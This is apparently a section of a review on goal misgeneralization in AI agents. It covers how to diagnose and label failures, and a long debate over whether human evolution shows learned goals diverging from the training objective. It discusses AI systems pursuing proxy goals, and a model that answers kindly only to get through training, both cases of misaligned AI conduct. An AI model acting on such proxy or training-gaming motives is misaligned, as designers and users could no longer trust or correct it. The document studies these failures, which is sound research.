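Experiments up to the time of Hadshar's review had shown only what Hadshar calls behavioural goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves as if it had another goal. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, said in an interview for the review that the term was perhaps "more as a shorthand", and that the system might simply be following the wrong heuristic. Hadshar suggests that the distinction between this behaviour and actually having learned the wrong goal may be misplaced. If a sufficiently capable system behaves as though its goal had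 misgeneralized, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal states.

Somebody whose scheduler keeps booking unwanted restaurants can decide to stop using it without knowing what goal it is pursuing. Choosing a repair requires knowing more than how the system behaved, because an agent that cannot detect the coin and one that ignores it can produce exactly the same run. Krakovna also thought that a proper diagnosis would need better tools for looking inside networks.

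It is easier to test whether anything inside an agent varies with the coin's position than to find out what the agent's goal is. The test needs only the picture, the network and careful controls. Identifying the goal also requires some agreement about what it means for a network to have one, and researchers don't have that. Hadshar wrote that researchers could observe a system's behaviour but not its inner workings. In the same year, however, Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese without first settling whether those channels were part of a belief or a motivation.

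A report on a failure is therefore most useful if it describes both what the agent competently did in the new conditions and why it missed the target. For the coin-blind agent, it might read "runs to the right-hand end; training never taught it to detect coins". If there is room for only one label, "goal misgeneralization" is the better choice when the target was in the input, because it tells readers that improving the agent's general skill may not help and may do harm. The label is premature if the target was not in the input, because an agent with the right goal might have gone to the same place, as in the two-room example.

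The table lists the evidence, verdicts and repairs for an agent that competently reaches the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues' verdicts apply only if the agent searches among possible plans.

| Situation | Evidence for it | Langosco and colleagues | Friedl and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the target | Observations stay identical when only the target moves | Goal failure | Goal failure only if another policy with the same input would do far better | Capability failure | Unclear, since the objective may be correct | Better sensor or memory, then varied training |
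| The network could not encode the target | Different targets give the same internal state whatever the weights; weaker evidence is that siblings with varied training also fail | Goal failure | Goal failure | Capability failure | Proxy alignment, or approximate alignment if the objective is nearly right | Larger network or added feature, then varied training |
| Training did not teach the target | A sibling pursues the target, and a probe that works on the sibling fails on this agent | Goal failure | Goal failure | Depends on how quickly tuning works | Proxy alignment | More varied training |
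| The agent encodes the target and does not act on it | A small probe finds the target but fails on an untrained network, and brief tuning changes what the agent pursues | Goal failure | Goal failure | Goal failure | Proxy alignment | Reweighting existing features |

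## Human ancestors and genetic fitness as a disputed case

Human evolution is the case that writers on AI alignment argue about most. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but ancestral humans had no concept of it. They wanted food, love and status, which tended to raise their fitness in the conditions they lived in, and people still want these things in very different conditions. If that counts as goal misgeneralization, a goal can misgeneralize in creatures that had no representation of the intended one.

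### Fitness as a reward

In the simplest sense, an individual's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) gives the example of peppered moths in a polluted city. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring, the average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for darker wings, which hide the moth better on sooty walls, might raise survival to 1.33% and fitness to 4. If half the moths are dark at the start, the ratio of dark to light grows by a third each generation, and almost 90% are dark after seven generations.

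An individual can also spread its genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them, for example by feeding a sister's children. Inclusive fitness adds this indirect contribution to the direct one.

In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, fitness to the reward, and human desires to the learned goals. Langosco and colleagues use it to illustrate proxy goals, since people care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. They expect learned proxies to be simpler than the intended goal or "denser", meaning that they give more frequent feedback. A meal relieves hunger within minutes, but people wait decades to learn how many grandchildren they have. They also cite Singh and colleagues, whose simulated bird ate far more worms when its reward was mostly for novelty, as a sign that creatures with limited minds can do better by pursuing a proxy.

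### Soares's argument

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, uses the analogy to predict what will happen when an AI system's abilities start to work far outside the conditions of its training. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection favoured apes that ate and mated in ways that spread their genes.
2. The apes did this because of hunger and pleasure. They could not have done it by reasoning about fitness, because they were incapable of such reasoning.
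3. Their human descendants became capable of it.
4. The descendants did not start eating and mating for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would resist anybody who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and have them calculate fitness instead.
5. So a system can gain the ability to understand the goal behind its training without coming to pursue that goal.

Soares expects the same of AI because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, but nothing comparable moves a system towards its designers' objectives. Clever people want more accurate beliefs, but they do not want to replace their enjoyment of meals with explicit calculations of fitness.

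In a footnote, Soares also responds to people who are reassured when language models do well on moral questions, arguing that doing well on tests of understanding doesn't show what a system will want when it becomes more capable. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think a chimp with an enhanced mind would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood fitness.

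### A motive that selection never had the chance to strengthen

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, a forum post from about 2025, gives the most direct reply. Starting from the second step, it argues that selection could not have made people care about fitness because nobody had the concept. For selection to strengthen the motive, some people would have had to want fitness, plan for it, carry out their plans, and do better as a result. Genes would also have had to influence how readily people did these things. Nobody wanted or planned for fitness, so the other conditions did not arise.

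Suppose a gene for wanting fitness had the same 4-to-3 advantage as the gene for dark wings in moths. It would spread from one person in a million to half the population in about 48 generations, but if nobody carried it, its share would stay at zero however large the advantage. A mutation can produce the first dark-winged moth, but it is hard to imagine one that produces a desire for something and the idea of that thing at the same time.

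The post contrasts this with current language models, which already have some understanding of kindness before their developers train them to be kind. It argues that further training strengthens whatever process inside the model produced the rewarded response. It therefore advises prompting the model to play a kind character first, so that its conception of kindness helps produce that response.

The reply therefore requires more than a model that has the concept of kindness. If the model gives kind answers for some other reason, such as getting through training, training will strengthen that reason. A commenter also objected that a model may have learned something close to kindness that would diverge from real kindness if a very capable system pursued it. The post's author largely accepted this and recommended training for corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) instead of kindness.

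### Counting grandchildren

Another commenter on the same post disputed that the missing concept was the obstacle. Early humans could count their surviving grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours' without knowing about genes, and many animals can probably do something similar. The number of surviving grandchildren is a very good proxy for fitness. If a missing concept were what stopped selection from producing people who pursue fitness, selection should have produced people who plan above all for grandchildren.

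The author answered that selection had done so to some degree. The commenter disagreed, reporting from introspection that picturing a couple of grandchildren feels nicer than picturing none, but picturing a hundred feels worse, and that the wish to read books drives daily behaviour far more than the wish for grandchildren does. The commenter also claimed that the same person would have higher fitness if a counter of grandchildren replaced all these motives, especially now, and probably in the ancestral environment too.

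The commenter offered four guesses about why selection did not take this route:

- **Limits on computation.** Working out that a good friendship in the tribe will eventually mean more grandchildren takes time that an ancestral human could spend better.
- **Limits on intelligence.** Ancestral humans may not have been capable of such long-term planning at all.
- **Path dependence.** Evolution adapts the machinery that already exists, even when a new design would be better.
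- **The indirect route from genes to thoughts.** Genes influence a person's goals only through a complicated process of development and learning, and perhaps no small genetic change would have turned up this particular wish.

The commenter expected the first to apply to AI systems too, and the second to apply at present. Path dependence would probably apply as well, though the commenter was less sure of this. The commenter expected the last to be weaker in AI systems, because a network's weights determine its internal states much more directly than genes determine thoughts. A system that kept learning after training would lose some of that advantage.

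In reply, the author restated the theory in terms of the conditions for selection. Nobody wished for genetic fitness, while people may have wished for grandchildren but either didn't plan for them or didn't benefit from planning, which might be due to limits on computation and intelligence. The author conceded that the restated theory is consistent with the evidence but doesn't explain it better than other theories do.

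That concession seems right, and it weakens the original reply. Having a concept is evidently not enough for selection to turn it into a dominant motive. But the grandchildren argument is also weaker than its proponent suggests. One modern person's introspection is thin evidence about ancestral motives, and the claim that someone who aimed to have many grandchildren would have done better 100,000 years ago is a guess. If most people could not plan for grandchildren, a mixture of hunger, affection and jealousy may have produced more grandchildren than the wish for them would have, much as in the case of Singh and colleagues' bird. Selection would then have favored that mixture, even though the concept of grandchildren is closer to genetic fitness.

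### Whether selection had a target

Both sides of that exchange assume that selection aimed at fitness, which Sotala denies. Sotala imagines breeding moths for lightness. The 100 moths carry 120 copies of the light version of a wing-colour gene and 80 of the dark version. The breeder lets the lighter-looking moths reproduce, and the next generation has 5,400 copies of the light version and 2,600 of the dark. The light version's fitness is therefore 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness. Whatever the breeder favours has higher fitness by definition, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

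Sotala argues that the equations are the same if birds do the choosing. In England, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when factories blackened the cities, then light ones again when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and spreads, but once every plant is a tree, they all put energy into trunks and produce less fruit.

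On this view, selection favoured many specific traits in humans, including caring about children, and people still have those traits. Sotala also denies that contraception broke a link between sex and children, because people have always had ways of limiting their families, including infanticide, and foragers had fewer children than farmers. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them. Sotala concludes that AI systems trained consistently for one thing might keep to it even better than humans have kept to the mixture of traits they were selected for.

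A commenter on the post accepts most of these facts but disputes what follows from them. Dark moths spread when darkness helped them survive and reproduce, so the commenter argues that survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favoured than any colour is. A changing environment is also normal in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo trained against versions of itself, and a tactic that wins against weak opponents stops earning reward once they learn to defend against it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favour opposite traits at different times, as when bacteria gain from producing a toxin, then from not producing it, then from producing it again.

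Sotala then separated two versions of the evolution argument. In the weaker version, motives that once served a purpose can persist after they stop serving it, so we should not assume that a trained system will keep doing what its designers intended. Sotala accepts this but rejects the stronger version, in which human behaviour has become completely divorced from the original goal, so an AI's behaviour will too. The commenter thought the argument had only ever needed the weaker version, which is enough for classifying a failure as goal misgeneralization.

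Steven Byrnes avoids the question of whether evolution has goals by replacing evolution with a designer who has them. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago so that each will have high inclusive fitness. She gives them an aversion to pain, a taste for sugar and so on, and tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped although none of them knows what fitness is. She then leaves them alone until 2025, when she finds people drinking cola, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Sotala is right that these behaviours come from the drives she installed, but they would still surprise her. Without fitness as an explicit goal, people's behaviour drifted further from it as their power to reshape their surroundings grew.

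Byrnes thinks this is also a closer match to AI development. Evolution set the rules by which a human brain learns, as a developer's code sets the rules by which a network learns. An adult's thoughts correspond to the trained network, and evolution never adjusted those directly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training, because what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, and selection then only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. These are good reasons not to infer from the human case how often AI systems will acquire wrong goals, but the case can still serve as an example of the kind of failure that can happen.

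### Whether human numbers show success

Another objection grants that fitness is the goal and says that humans are very successful at it. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, scores a typical great ape species at 1 on fitness and humans above 10,000. If greater intelligence tended to turn species away from fitness, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing, but nobody has found any. For Cannell, it doesn't matter that most people never think about fitness, because selection works by trying many variants, most individuals in many species leave no offspring, and only the species' total counts. Katja Grace made a related case in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), describing humans as "weirdly aligned with natural selection". One reply was that this shows at most that AI systems will be good at surviving,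 not that they will do what their designers wanted.

The main reply to Cannell came from the forum user TekhneMakre, first in comments and then in their written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre says that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to total numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that carriers of a gene always have 10% more surviving children than non-carriers, but that the gene lowers everybody's number of surviving children as it spreads, by 30% once everyone carries it. A population that was stable before the gene appeared will end up shrinking by 23% per generation, since 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, but the gene will still spread at every stage. Cannell answered that selection between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre thought that selection between groups was much too weak to matter,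 which is also the reason to judge people as individuals and not as a species.

Most individuals do not try very hard to spread their genes. TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are interested in donating sperm, that many people who could raise children have sex while avoiding pregnancy, and that the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of oneself is repulsive. Cannell offered exceptions, such as men who went to great lengths, and even committed crimes, to father children through sperm donation. TekhneMakre agreed that these men mostly count, but said that there are very few of them.

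They also disagreed about what the population figures are evidence of. TekhneMakre argued that technology gives people power to do whatever they want, and that a larger population is a temporary side effect of that power. Cannell said that calling it temporary assumes the catastrophe in dispute, and that only the historical record should count. But the historical record includes what people say they want and what they do when they have a choice. Byrnes notes that most countries now have fewer births than the roughly 2.1 per woman that would keep their populations steady.

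TekhneMakre eventually gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution does not plan or have preferences about the future. TekhneMakre instead proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for a process that selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The term assumes only that selection applied some criterion, not that evolution has a goal. This answers both Sotala and Cannell, and it is close to what Langosco and colleagues need from the example.

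### The concept that arrived late

The disagreement between Cannell and TekhneMakre is partly about what counts as doing badly at the intended goal. Humans do well compared with other apes but badly compared with what a determined person could achieve, and applying Langosco and colleagues' definition requires choosing between these standards. Friedl and colleagues' standard is the best possible policy, and modern people fall far short of it. But their definition also requires near-optimal behavior at some other objective, and people pursue too many things at once to meet that condition. Hubinger and colleagues' "proxy alignment" fits more easily, since people plan, and they plan for things that used to go together with fitness.

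Under the capability condition of Shah and colleagues, whether a childless person shows a goal failure oddly depends on when that person lived. Nobody could have pursued fitness under that description before William Hamilton set out the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964, though people could have tried to have as many grandchildren as possible. A strict judge might therefore have called a childless city-dweller in 1900 incapable of pursuing the intended goal. Someone today can read about fitness, work out how to raise it and donate to a sperm bank, so the same choices now count as a goal failure. The verdict changed when the concept became available, as the verdict on the flight-booking program did when it received a fourth number.

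Human history is also a rough version of the counterfactual test, in which an agent is given the missing representation to see whether its behaviour changes. People who could reason with the concept of genetic fitness learned it, nothing forced them to act on it, and most went on as before. So a lack of the concept cannot explain why people today do not pursue fitness. The fifth step of Soares's argument, that understanding the goal behind one's own training does not make one want to pursue it, therefore holds for them.

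The test is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if people had had the concept while their motives were evolving. Selection shaped hunger and affection for millions of years without it, and has had only two or three generations since 1964. In terms of the tuning test, the further training has barely begun. Cannell expects that if people's other motives stopped producing enough children, genes for consciously pursuing fitness would become more common. This might happen, but it could take longer than the current way of life lasts. A commenter on Cannell's post doubted that evolutionary timescales still matter, because culture now changes much faster.

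The human case is therefore closest to a coin-blind agent that receives a coin detector after training and keeps running to the right. It is weaker evidence about a system that had the concept from the beginning, as language models do with kindness. The grandchildren argument is more relevant to such systems, and so are the bird classifiers, which could already tell birds apart before they came to rely on backgrounds. But a new last layer corrected most of the classifiers' reliance on backgrounds, and nobody has found a similarly quick correction for people.
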